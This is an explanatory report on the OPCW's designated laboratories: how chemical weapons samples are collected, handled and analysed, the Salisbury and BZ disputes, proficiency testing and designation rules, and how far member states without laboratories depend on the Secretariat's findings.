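# OPCW designated laboratories and member states' dependence on the Secretariat's chemical weapons findings

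## The chemical weapons treaty and the states that depend on its Secretariat

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans states from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. It came into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 members, according to WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2026), a briefing for a model United Nations conference. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, puts the treaty into practice.

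Each member state, or State Party, has a vote in the OPCW, and sometimes that vote depends on whether another member has used a nerve agent, a poison such as sarin that disables the nerves controlling muscles and breathing. A government facing such a vote typically has a report by the OPCW's staff, a denial from the accused state, and no laboratory of its own that has been proven able to detect the agent in soil. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) shows that in March 2026 only 24 states had a laboratory that the OPCW had certified for soil, water and similar samples, so the other 169 rely on analysis done by others when they vote.

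### What the Convention bans

Under Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (OPCW edition), each State Party promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations for using them, or to help anyone else do so. Members that owned such weapons also had to destroy them, and have now destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they declared. A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last item, a rocket filled with about 4.5 kg of sarin, on 7 July 2023. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the OPCW's new role as preventing the weapons' re-emergence. Disputed incidents are a growing part of that work. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), Fernando Arias, then head of the organisation, said the growing number of allegations of use was "of great concern".

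Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical, and any precursor (an ingredient for making one), is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a precursor of mustard gas, but factories also turn it into pesticides, plastics and dyes, as Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog opens new lab as end nears for deadly munitions* points out. An annex to the Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, but these are used for inspections and do not limit the ban, so a poison on no schedule is still a chemical weapon if someone uses it to kill.

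The treaty allows police to use tear gas on crowds at home but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. Finding tear gas in a sample is therefore not enough to indicate a breach, because the same compound could come from either use.

### Who reports and who decides

*Article VIII* of the Convention sets up the Conference of the States Parties, the Executive Council and the Technical Secretariat. The Secretariat, a permanent staff of inspectors, scientists and administrators under a Director-General, inspects, investigates and reports. The Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once. The UK government congratulated Sabrina Dallafior on winning that recommendation in November 2025. The catalogue in Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* shows that she held the post by October 2026. Secretariat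 staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government, and governments promise in return not to try to influence them.

The two political organs, the Executive Council and the Conference, decide how to respond to a report. The Council has 41 members, who serve two-year terms. When it doubts a state's compliance, it consults that state, can ask it to fix the problem by a deadline, and can refer the matter to the Conference with recommendations. The Conference consists of all member states and normally meets once a year. If a state ignores the Council's request, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend that state's rights. It may also recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and in particularly grave cases it must take the issue to the United Nations.

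These powers are in use. *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Syria regained its vote in July 2026. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank lists the November 2025 decision in which the Conference left the question to the Council. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), written for Syria's state news agency, reports that the Council decided by consensus.

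The Convention divides the Council's seats among five regional groups of member states. As a rule, some of each group's seats go to the states with the largest chemical industries in the region.

| Regional group | Council seats | Seats meant for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
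| Western European and other states | 10 | 5 |
| One seat rotating between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | none |

The "other states" in the Western group include the United States, Canada and Australia.

The Council and the Conference treat abstentions differently, which matters to a government that is unsure what to believe. On matters of substance, the Conference seeks consensus. If that fails, it waits 24 hours and then decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting, so abstentions are not counted. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so 14 abstentions defeat a proposal just as 14 votes against it would.

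That arithmetic partly explains why Council elections are contentious. On 24 November 2026 Russia, with 46 votes, lost the contest for Eastern European seats to Poland and Estonia. It was Russia's fourth failure in a row, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026) reported that Russia's representative complained that states with shared military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the Council. If the count is right, those states can block any decision of substance, though they would still need many others to pass one.

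Members used to rely more on consensus, which lets a delegation with no opinion on the chemistry keep quiet. But they could not agree on a final document at their five-yearly review in May 2023, according to SIPRI, and in November 2025 the Chinese diplomat Wang Daxue complained that "calling for a vote is increasingly defaulted to" (China Daily, 2025). China would prefer a return to consensus, which also gives each objector more power. The more often members vote, the more often a state without a laboratory has to take a side or abstain.

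### What a report can establish

A report on a suspected attack can make three separate claims: that a certain chemical is present, that someone used it as a weapon, and that a particular party did so. Establishing each claim takes different skills.

To identify the chemical, analytical chemists need sensitive instruments, reference data for comparison, and a record showing that the sample they test came from the site. They may be quite certain which chemical it is and still not know whether it was used as a weapon, since many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses.

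Investigators need evidence from outside the laboratory to show that a chemical was used as a weapon. When use is alleged, the Convention gives them the right to enter the affected area, hospitals and refugee camps, to interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff, and to see any available medical histories. They may collect soil, air, water, snow, blood, urine and tissue, along with the remains of munitions. To interpret this evidence, a team needs chemists, doctors who can recognise poisoning, munitions specialists and trained interviewers. An industrial chemical in the ground might have leaked from a factory, but that explanation is much less plausible when the chemical is found beside a burst shell and a hospital ward is full of patients with matching symptoms.

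Attribution means identifying who used a chemical weapon, and it draws on military analysis at least as much as on chemistry. Investigators need to know who held the ground, who had the aircraft or the launcher, and who gave the orders. The Convention makes limited provision for attribution. Investigators must report any impurities or other substances found in laboratory analysis that might help identify where a weapon came from. WFUNA's guide defines attribution as "scientifically linking a chemical weapon to its source", which is too narrow, because chemists might match sarin to one country's stockpile and still not know who fired it. In Syria, the Secretariat has one team to establish whether chemical weapons were used and a separate team, created after a 2018 decision, to identify the perpetrators.

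A government can therefore consistently accept that sarin was in the soil and that it came from a weapon, yet reject the named culprit. Expertise on one of these claims also gives little authority on the others, so a state with an excellent chemical laboratory may be no better than other states at judging an argument about flight paths.

### National laboratories and the OPCW's own

The Secretariat uses designated laboratories for off-site chemical analysis. These are national laboratories that the Director-General has certified for this work. A diagram in Atas's slides on the Convention shows the usual route. Inspectors may first analyze samples on site. The samples then go to the OPCW's own laboratory, which gives them new codes and sends them to two designated laboratories.

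OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* gives the official reason for the arrangement, which is that it produces independent and impartial evidence. This reasoning is sound, because an accused state could dismiss results from a single laboratory run by the Secretariat as the investigators checking their own work. It would be harder to dismiss the same result from two outside laboratories working separately. Cost probably matters too. *Article VIII* requires the Secretariat to keep its staff to the minimum it needs, and its whole budget for 2024 was about €80.5 million, while a number of governments already maintain laboratories for defence against chemical weapons.

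The drawback is that many of these laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries. In a WiredGov notice, *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025), Britain's defence laboratory calls its designated facility a "critical UK sovereign capability". So although the network is independent of the Secretariat, it is not independent of governments. The OPCW also does not tell the public which laboratories worked on which case. It says this confidentiality protects their independence, but it prevents outsiders from checking which governments' laboratories produced a result.

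The OPCW's own laboratory opened in 1996 in a rented building in Rijswijk, just outside The Hague, which it outgrew. Its early work supported weapons destruction and routine industry inspections. It is now part of the Centre for Chemistry and Technology (ChemTech Centre) in nearby Pijnacker-Nootdorp, which the Dutch king opened on 12 May 2023 (OPCW, 2023) and which also houses equipment, training areas and research. Chemistry World expected the centre to give the organisation more time for forensic work and for chemicals with both civilian and military uses.

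The OPCW Laboratory influences findings mainly because it handles samples on their way to the national laboratories and runs the proficiency tests, regular examinations on unknown chemicals, that determine which national laboratories qualify. A Dutch accreditation body checks that the OPCW Laboratory runs these tests to an international standard, according to OPCW (2026), so there is some outside control over the testing.

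Voluntary donations of about €34.6 million paid for the new centre, according to OPCW's *Centre for Chemistry and Technology*. The European Union, Canada and the United States gave roughly three-fifths of that. China gave $30,000, and Russia is not listed among the donors. These figures are weak evidence of bias in the chemical analysis, because laboratories in China, Iran and Russia take the same tests and hold the same designation as those in Britain and the United States. A government that already regards the Secretariat as a Western body can still cite the donations to support that view.

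### What technical dependence means

A technically dependent state relies on others' analysis because it cannot check a technical finding itself. The same dependence would arise under an agreement that limited what AI systems may do, because someone would have to test the systems and few governments have the specialists, computing power and access to do it. The rest would have to decide whether another state had broken the agreement based on tests they could not run.

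A state may depend on the Secretariat because it cannot repeat an analysis, or because it cannot judge whether someone else did the analysis properly. To repeat an analysis, it needs some of the sample and a laboratory with the right instruments and practised staff. Judging one requires only a chemist who can read the results and knows to check whether the record of custody had gaps, whether control samples from clean ground nearby tested negative, and whether both laboratories found the same compound. A country with no prospect of a designated laboratory may well have such a chemist at a university or customs laboratory.

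When the OPCW investigates an alleged use under the Convention's own procedure, the Director-General must send the final report to every State Party. The report must describe the investigation stage by stage, including where and when the team took samples, and include supporting evidence such as the scientific analyses. A separate annex on confidentiality restricts what staff may pass on beyond that. How well a state can judge a finding therefore depends on both its own experts and how much the Secretariat puts into the report. More detail would help a state with one good chemist far more than a state with none.

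Access to samples is a tighter constraint, and it also limits states that have laboratories. Under the Convention's sampling rules for alleged use, only the inspected state is entitled to leftover material, and only if it asks and the team could not take duplicates. A government whose laboratory the OPCW did not pick for the case will usually have no sample to analyse. In most disputes, then, a designated laboratory's value to its government is its staff, who do this work professionally and can tell a sound report from a weak one.

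## How a sample becomes a laboratory finding

Inspectors collect, seal, divide and ship the sample. The Director-General chooses the laboratories, their chemists analyse the sample and report their results, and the Secretariat condenses those reports into a finding. A government that never handles the sample has to trust the people who carry out these steps. The early steps matter at least as much as the chemistry, because even an excellent laboratory can analyse only the material it receives.

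### Collecting and dividing the sample

The default sampling rules are in Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *General Rules of Verification*. During an ordinary inspection, say of a chemical plant, the inspected state's own people take the samples while the inspectors watch, unless both sides have agreed beforehand that the inspectors may do it. After an alleged attack, those people may work for the suspected attacker, so Part XI, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, sets different rules. The inspectors may collect whatever types and quantities of sample they consider necessary, and the state helps only if they ask, under their supervision. Where the two Parts differ, Part XI prevails.

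The state must also let inspectors take samples from neighbouring areas, which show whether a chemical is present only where the attack allegedly happened or all over the district, as a pesticide might be. The Convention calls these "control samples", but this report calls them background samples because laboratory chemists use "control samples" for something else, which became important in the Salisbury case.

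The inspected state has the right to keep a portion of every sample, or to take a duplicate, and to be present when inspectors analyse samples on site. According to an OPCW explainer from about 2014, inspectors usually divide each sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state for reference, use two for on-site analysis, and set five aside in case the sample has to go abroad. The inspected state can therefore run its own analysis and challenge the result, but a government accused of an attack in another country does not receive a portion to test.

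If the team leader thinks on-site analysis is not enough, he or she recommends sending samples to designated laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two of them to analyse the samples, and the Director-General selects them. The Annex itself contains no criteria for that choice and does not, for example, bar laboratories that belong to the accuser, the accused or their allies.

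### The journey to the laboratories

In early 2003 the Secretariat rehearsed the whole process, from sample to laboratory finding. The published record, OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003), names every laboratory that took part, which the OPCW does not do in real cases.

A defence laboratory in Singapore prepared an organic liquid as mock evidence for an exercise. On 25 January the exercise leader divided it into vials, sealed them and packed them in a transport container. No available carrier flew to the Netherlands, so the container went by cargo plane to Luxembourg and then by road, with a Secretariat escort, to the OPCW Laboratory in Rijswijk. It arrived at 00:30 on 30 January. Staff locked it in an archive that nobody could enter alone, and in the morning they checked the seals and the weight of the vials for signs of tampering.

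These checks support the chain of custody, the record of who held a sample from collection to analysis. Fibre-optic seals protected the container in transit, and the escort kept the documents, so the haulage firm never needed access to the sample.

The exercise leader described the liquid's appearance over a secure telephone so that the OPCW Laboratory could prepare two identical-looking decoys for each analysing laboratory while the container was still on its way. One was a matrix blank, a similar liquid that the staff had tested to confirm it contained none of the chemicals on the Convention's lists. The other was a control sample, a similar liquid to which they had added a known amount of a relevant chemical. Each laboratory then received the sample and the two decoys in three vials that it could not tell apart.

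The decoys test the laboratory. If its chemists report a banned chemical in the blank, they have contaminated something or read too much into their data. If they miss the chemical in the control, a report of "nothing found" in the real sample is weak evidence that the chemical is absent. Laboratories also add a check of their own, called a method blank (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024, *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory*). The chemists take it through the same preparation as the samples to catch contamination from their own glassware or solvents.

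The three sets went to Britain, South Africa and the United States. The British set crossed the North Sea by ferry and stayed overnight in Harwich during a storm. The American set arrived last, on 7 February, partly because the airline had not received an airport clearance. Air transport is generally a weak point because airlines and individual pilots may refuse to carry such samples, even when the Director-General has invoked the special provision that permits it.

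Each laboratory had fourteen days. All three identified the chemical in the control, none reported anything in the blank, and all found the same listed chemical in the "authentic" sample. One also reported a second listed chemical in that sample, detected only after concentrating the liquid considerably. The OPCW still judged the results consistent, which was reasonable because a laboratory that concentrates a sample more can detect more chemicals without contradicting the others. But in a real dispute, an accused state could use the extra chemical to challenge the findings.

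The exercise took 30 days from the leader's departure to the last report. In a real investigation of alleged use, the team must submit its final report within 30 days of returning to base, so one or two missed flights could use up much of the spare time. The exercise also exposed a security gap at Rijswijk, and the Secretariat concluded that the building would need guards around the clock whenever it held real samples.

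### Identifying the chemical

The main instrument for this work combines gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. It heats a little of the prepared sample into a vapour, and a stream of gas carries the vapour through a long, thin, coated tube. Some compounds cling to the coating more than others, so different compounds come out at different times. As each one emerges, the instrument bombards it with electrons, which break its molecules into charged fragments, and then sorts the fragments by mass. This gives the chemist the time each compound took to come through and the pattern of its fragments, called a mass spectrum.

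Some compounds do not vaporise well, including many that form when a warfare agent breaks down. For those, chemists often use liquid chromatography, in which a liquid carries the sample through the tube.

To identify the compound, the chemist needs something to compare it with. *Chemical Forensics* (2026), by the OPCW's scientific advisers, gives two options: a pure sample of the suspected chemical, known as a reference standard, or an entry in a library of spectra such as the OPCW's database. The database covered about 5,000 compounds in 2014, but it cannot cover every poison the Convention bans.

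A library match can also be wrong. Koester, Alfaro and colleagues (2026), in *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals*, describe a case at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the American laboratory in the 2003 exercise. During an OPCW proficiency test, their software compared an unknown compound with a widely used commercial library and named a candidate with 85% probability. The chemists then made a pure sample of that candidate, but it came out of the instrument at a different time from the unknown and had a different spectrum. They used further techniques, including nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how the hydrogen atoms in a molecule are placed. These pointed to another compound, made of the same atoms in a different arrangement. A pure sample of this second compound matched the unknown, and the library entry turned out to be wrong.

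A single technique is not enough, because two compounds may produce similar fragments or a database may contain an error. A second method that measures a different property is much less likely to produce the same mistake. The member states wrote this into OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), under which laboratories should use at least two techniques that give consistent results, and must state whether they relied on a standard, a database or their own interpretation. Formally, these criteria govern only the tests. But the Secretariat used proficiency-test criteria to evaluate the results of the 2003 exercise, and laboratories have good reason to analyse real samples the way they have practised.

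### What a second laboratory adds

A finding is less vulnerable to the weaknesses of one method when a second technique is used, and to the mistakes of one team when a second laboratory analyses the sample. The second laboratory helps less if both laboratories tend to be wrong about the same samples.

If each laboratory errs with probability p and the correlation between their errors is r, the chance that both err is p² + r·p(1−p). An r of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and an r of 1 means they always coincide. The first term is the chance of both erring if the errors were independent, and the second is what the correlation adds. The table uses 5% for p as an illustration, not an estimate of how often designated laboratories err.

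| Correlation between errors (r) | Both laboratories err | Exactly one errs | If the first errs, chance that the second does too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 8.6% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 100% |

A single laboratory has a 5% risk of error. If a second laboratory's errors are unrelated to the first's, the risk that both are wrong is a twentieth of that. At a correlation of 0.5, it is still about half. When exactly one laboratory errs (third column), the two results disagree, which alerts the Secretariat to a problem. Correlated errors produce fewer of these warnings.

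The formula slightly overstates the risk of a false finding, because both laboratories would have to report the same wrong chemical, and independent errors will usually differ. Laboratories are more likely to make the same mistake if their errors have a shared cause. For example, two laboratories that both relied on the faulty library entry that Koester and colleagues found could have made the same false identification. Shared training, preparation methods or suppliers of reference chemicals could have a similar effect.

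The formula does not cover some failures. If someone planted the chemical before the inspectors arrived, or swapped the vials before the Secretariat divided them, both laboratories would correctly identify what they received, but the finding would still be misleading. Only the custody record and evidence from the site can reveal such tampering, however many laboratories test the sample.

### Salisbury, 2018

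On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nick Bailey, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down tested samples from the victims. McLeish's *The Skripal case* recounts that on 12 March Prime Minister Theresa May told parliament that the poison was a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed, and that Russia was very probably responsible. Russia denied it. Porton Down is an OPCW designated laboratory, so few people could seriously doubt its competence, but it belonged to the government making the accusation.

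Britain asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which the Secretariat helps a member state at that state's request. It relied on the paragraph of Article VIII about technical assistance, and the Director-General accepted the request. Such a visit is separate from the formal investigation of alleged use described in Part XI. Russia's ambassador argued that the Convention has no provision for this kind of assistance.

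The team did its main work from 21 to 23 March. According to OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), it gathered three sets of material:

- blood from the three patients, whose identities the team checked against official photo documents;
- environmental samples that it collected itself from places where the chemical might remain;
- portions of samples that the British authorities had taken earlier, so that it could check Britain's analysis.

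The three kinds of sample differ in what they can prove. The British portions could show whether Porton Down had analysed its samples correctly, but not whether the samples were genuine. The team's own environmental samples removed the need to trust British sampling, though by then the site had been under British control for 17 days. The blood samples are the hardest to dismiss, because anyone faking that evidence would have had to expose three hospital patients to the chemical or interfere with vials that the OPCW's own team had filled and kept in its custody.

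According to *Novichok between opinion and fact*, an article on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, two designated laboratories analysed the blood and two others analysed the environmental samples, so each kind of evidence had the Convention's minimum of two laboratories. Their results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and showed that all three patients had been exposed to it. British officials had briefed the visiting team, so it already knew which chemical Britain had identified. The OPCW did not state in its public summary whether it had told the four laboratories what to expect. That would be useful to know, because a shared expectation is another way for errors to become correlated.

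The Secretariat then condensed the finding in two stages. It turned the laboratories' reports into a classified report, which went to Britain and, at Britain's request, to all other member states. It also published a two-page summary that left out the chemical's name. The other members saw the classified report only because Britain agreed, whereas a formal investigation would not have required its consent.

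The OPCW reported that the chemical was very pure but did not say who was responsible. According to a United Nations account of the Security Council's April meeting, several delegates argued that only a state-sponsored laboratory could have made it, while others stressed that the OPCW had assigned no responsibility. A Russian defence ministry chemist had already told the Executive Council that any modern laboratory with the right equipment and staff could make such compounds. High purity alone cannot identify the maker, though it probably reduces the number of possible ones.

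Russia also listed questions that the report had left unanswered. One, in a document circulated at the United Nations (2018), was how a chemical supposedly unstable in damp conditions could have survived outdoors at high concentration for almost three weeks. The OPCW's public summary contains no explanation. The question is fair for the environmental samples, but it casts little doubt on the blood results.

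### The dispute over BZ

On 14 April, two days after the summary came out, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had confidential results from one of the laboratories, the Swiss government's in Spiez. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that he cited a document dated 27 March. Lavrov claimed that the samples contained both BZ, a drug that incapacitates people for days, and a precursor of it. He also claimed that the United States and Britain had once held BZ in their arsenals. According to TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*, his central complaint was that the OPCW had left these results out of its report.

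Spiez could not answer because it had signed a confidentiality agreement with the OPCW. Its spokesman told Russian media, "We cannot say or confirm or deny anything."

Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü replied on 18 April in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), explaining that the BZ precursor had been in the control sample. The OPCW Laboratory had put it there as a routine check, two designated laboratories had found it, and the Secretariat had recorded this in its report. The precursor had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury, and the laboratories had identified no other chemical.

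This explanation fits the procedure that the OPCW had rehearsed fifteen years earlier. If a laboratory receives several vials without knowing which is the decoy, its report will list the decoy's contents along with those of the other vials. Anyone who obtained that report without knowing which vial was the decoy could mistake its contents for a finding about the real sample, or present them as one. The explanation does not account for everything Lavrov alleged, since he spoke of BZ itself as well as its precursor, and Üzümcü's statement flatly contradicts him about BZ itself.

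Two further points count against the Russian version. The German broadcaster DW reported that Lavrov also acknowledged that the samples contained A-234, a novichok, although he called it strange that such a volatile substance was still there. The OPCW team had also received information on the patients' levels of acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that nerve agents disable and BZ does not. A doctor could use this information to judge whether BZ would explain the illness.

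Lavrov claimed that the report omitted the Spiez results, while Üzümcü told the Council that it included the precursor finding. A state without a laboratory could have settled this part of the dispute by reading the classified text, which every member state had access to. It could not have confirmed which vial the precursor came from. Agreement between the two laboratories does not settle that question, because both would have found the precursor in whichever vial the Secretariat had put it. The answer depends on the OPCW Laboratory's own record of what it placed in each vial, so at this step members rely on the Secretariat alone, however many national laboratories take part.

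### What laboratory secrecy protects and what it costs

Earlier that April, the Secretariat had refused Russia's request for the names of the team leader and the laboratories. According to McLeish, the Director-General told the Council that the Secretariat normally discloses team members' identities and planning details only to the state hosting the visit. Britain was both host and accuser, so it could learn things about the mission that Russia could not.

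The events around Spiez show why a laboratory might want to stay anonymous. *Salisbury attack*, a news report from later in 2018, describes how alleged Russian spies set out for the laboratory with equipment they could have used to spy on it, before the authorities sent them back to Russia. Officials at Spiez also reported cyberattacks, including a fake conference invitation that carried malicious software. Anonymity makes it harder to steal or tamper with results and shields chemists from pressure by their own and foreign governments. Some governments might stop offering their laboratories if working on a case always made a laboratory a target.

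But the protection is fragile, because the network includes so few countries that a careless remark can be enough to identify a laboratory. According to The Trench, the Swiss foreign ministry had all but identified Spiez on 27 March by saying it was waiting for the results of investigations before drawing conclusions. Once Spiez was named, secrecy kept it from correcting a claim about its own findings, and it had to wait four days for the OPCW to do so.

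Üzümcü confirmed in the same speech that the Secretariat also withholds the laboratories' full reports from member states, again to protect the laboratories' identities. For a formal inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Secretariat to include detailed information on the laboratories' equipment and methods in its final report. Members should therefore at least learn how the chemists worked, but only from the Secretariat's account. Withholding the full reports hurts a state with one good chemist and no laboratory more than withholding the names does, because the chemist could check whether the spectra support the identification without knowing who recorded them.

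A government that does not know which laboratories worked on a case cannot tell whether their countries belong to the same military alliance, or whether the laboratories share methods and reference material. It therefore cannot judge how correlated their errors are, which determines how much the second laboratory's result adds to the first. Üzümcü assured the Council that the Secretariat had carried out the Salisbury work without the involvement or support of other member states. That may well be true of the visit, but national laboratories did the analysis.

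Secrecy during an investigation seems justified, given what happened at Spiez, but the case for keeping everything secret afterwards is weaker. The Secretariat could give members the laboratories' reports under code numbers, with identifying details removed, although specialists might still recognise a colleague's methods. It could also declare that none of the laboratories belonged to the accuser or the accused, which would reveal very little. Naming the laboratories years later is also possible. In *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013*, Dutch and German laboratories published their matching results on tissue from one victim under their own names, with enough detail for other chemists to examine the evidence.

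## How laboratories qualify, and which states have one

The OPCW publishes each named laboratory's proficiency test results, chemical by chemical, but does not tell the public which laboratories worked on a case. A government that cannot read the laboratories' reports on the Salisbury samples can still look up how well each laboratory has recently identified chemicals hidden in test samples. These results are the best public evidence of how far to trust the analysis. They also give a government without a designated laboratory a fair idea of how hard it would be to qualify one.

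### How the test works

The environmental test, on soil, water and similar material, takes place twice a year. The member states adopted its rules, *Criteria for the Conduct of OPCW/PTS Proficiency Testing* (OPCW, 1997), at their first Conference. The OPCW Laboratory organises each test with two national laboratories, one to prepare the samples and one to help mark the answers, and the pair changes every time. In the 56th test, which ran from October 2024 to March 2025, Britain's Porton Down prepared the samples and a Brazilian army laboratory marked the results (OPCW, 2025). For the 2026 biomedical test, on material from the human body, the OPCW named a British laboratory to help with the samples and a Chinese military one with the marking (OPCW, 2025).

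Pairing laboratories from different political camps makes it harder for one camp to bias the scoring, but the OPCW does not always do this. The two laboratories that assisted with the 57th test were from Finland and the United States, which both belong to the Western regional group.

Each participant receives six samples in two sets. As in the 2003 rehearsal, each set has a main sample, a blank and a control. The preparers spike the main samples with chemicals at 1 to 50 parts per million. Koester and colleagues explain that the preparers often add diesel fuel or other interfering substances to make the chemicals harder to identify. One or two of the chemicals are often missing from the databases, according to Bekiroğlu Ataş, who heads a designated laboratory in Türkiye's health ministry. *History of Organophosphorus Compounds*, a 2025 review, counts 376 spiking chemicals in the first 55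 tests, or about seven per test. Half of them belonged to the phosphorus family that includes the nerve agents.

A laboratory has 15 days from opening the samples to sending its report. A Porton Down scientist, in the notice carried by WiredGov, called it "a stressful time, working weekends and long hours". The ratings are:

- **A**: the laboratory finds every spiking chemical and supports each one with enough data.
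- **B**: it does so for all but one.
- **C**: it does so for more than half.
- **D**: it does so for fewer than half.
- **F**: it reports a false positive. An F with an asterisk means that its report came late or never came.

A laboratory gets credit for identifying a chemical only if its data prove the identification. In the 58th test, from October 2025 to March 2026, a Hungarian army laboratory correctly reported all seven chemicals but received a D because its data were insufficient for all of them. The rule suits the network's purpose, since an unsupported claim that soil contained sarin would not withstand a dispute in the Executive Council.

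The rule on false positives is harsher. Under the OPCW performance criteria of 1997, a false positive is any reported chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there, and a laboratory that reports even one fails the whole test. Laboratories therefore have good reason to leave out anything they are unsure of. In the 56th, 57th and 58th tests together, rated participants submitted 64 reports on time. Only one contained a false positive, whereas laboratories missed or poorly documented 118 of the 471 chemicals they could have scored. Many of those laboratories were not designated, so the miss rate overstates the network's weakness. Still, governments should treat "the laboratories found sarin" in an OPCW report as better supported than "the laboratories found nothing". The control sample in a real case partly reduces this difference.

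Participants see a preliminary evaluation, discuss it with the Secretariat and have two weeks to comment. Any laboratory that made a mistake must then explain the cause and what it has done about it before it can take the next test.

### Winning and losing designation

To be designated for environmental samples, a laboratory needs accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. An outside accreditation body must confirm that the laboratory meets the standard specifically for the analysis of chemical warfare agents. The laboratory must also have taken part in at least three of the last five tests, and its three most recent ratings must be all A's or two A's and a B. After that, it must take part at least once per calendar year. Preparing or marking a test counts as taking part and normally brings an A.

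In practice, according to Bekiroğlu Ataş, a laboratory can miss only one chemical in three consecutive tests. Suppose that each test has seven chemicals and that the laboratory finds and documents each one with probability q, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting the standard, by failing on at most one of the 21 chemicals, is then q²¹ + 21q²⁰(1 − q). That chance is 98% when q is 99%, 72% when q is 95%, and 36% when q is 90%. Some chemicals are much harder than others, so the real odds will differ, but the calculation suggests why competent laboratories sometimes drop out.

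Qualifying can take years. The Turkish health ministry's laboratory began taking the tests in 2017, gained accreditation in 2019 and received designation in 2024, after scoring A's in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

A laboratory that no longer meets the criteria may be suspended, which leaves it on the list, or may lose its designation. Either way, it receives no more real samples until it meets the criteria again. The Executive Council distinguished between the two penalties in June 2000, in decision EC-XX/DEC.3. The OPCW's notices on the environmental network cite that decision without repeating its terms, but the practice is fairly clear from the published ratings.

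The OPCW does not name the laboratories it suspends, but in the three editions of its list that can be checked, the number of suspensions matches the number of laboratories whose grades fell short of three A's or two A's and a B. In the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for Authentic Environmental Sample Analysis* (2021), three laboratories fell short, and the OPCW reported three suspensions. France's laboratory and one of Russia's had two B's and an A, and Spain's had a C and two A's. In the August 2024 list, only Romania's fell short, and there was one suspension. In the March 2026 list, four fell short, and there were four suspensions. The four suspended in 2026 were very probably the laboratories of Japan, Poland and Romania and one of India's two.

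Suspension therefore seems to be the penalty for missing too many chemicals, and it can last a long time. Romania's laboratory got a C in 2022, a D in 2024 and another C in 2025, and was still on the list in March 2026. Poland's laboratory got a C in the 57th test and took the 58th as an unrated trial participant. It found all seven chemicals, but the result did not improve its record.

A laboratory can lose its designation entirely for at least two reasons. One is failing to take part in a test for a year, according to the preamble of the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015). The other appears to be reporting a false positive. Koester and colleagues write that a laboratory that misidentifies a chemical loses its designation, and the OPCW's biomedical rules expressly exclude false positives from the failures that lead only to suspension. Algeria's case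 is consistent with this. Its laboratory was on the list in August 2024, reported one false positive in the 57th test, and was no longer listed by March 2026.

### Three recent tests

| Test | Spiking chemicals | A | B | C | D | F | Late or no report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56th (2024–25) | 8 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| 57th (2025) | 7 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
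| 58th (2025–26) | 7 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

The totals include the two assisting laboratories in each test, both of which received an A.

The OPCW evaluation of the 56th test labels the eight chemicals A to H. They were ingredients or breakdown products of warfare agents rather than complete agents, and such traces are often all that inspectors can hope to find in soil weeks after an attack. Thiodiglycol (C) is a breakdown product of mustard gas, and pinacolyl alcohol (D) is an ingredient of the nerve agent soman. Methylphosphonic acid, which several nerve agents leave behind, appeared twice, as A and E, presumably because the preparers put it in two different samples. Japan's laboratory found it once and missed it once, so whether a laboratory finds a chemical can depend as much on the surrounding material as on the chemical itself.

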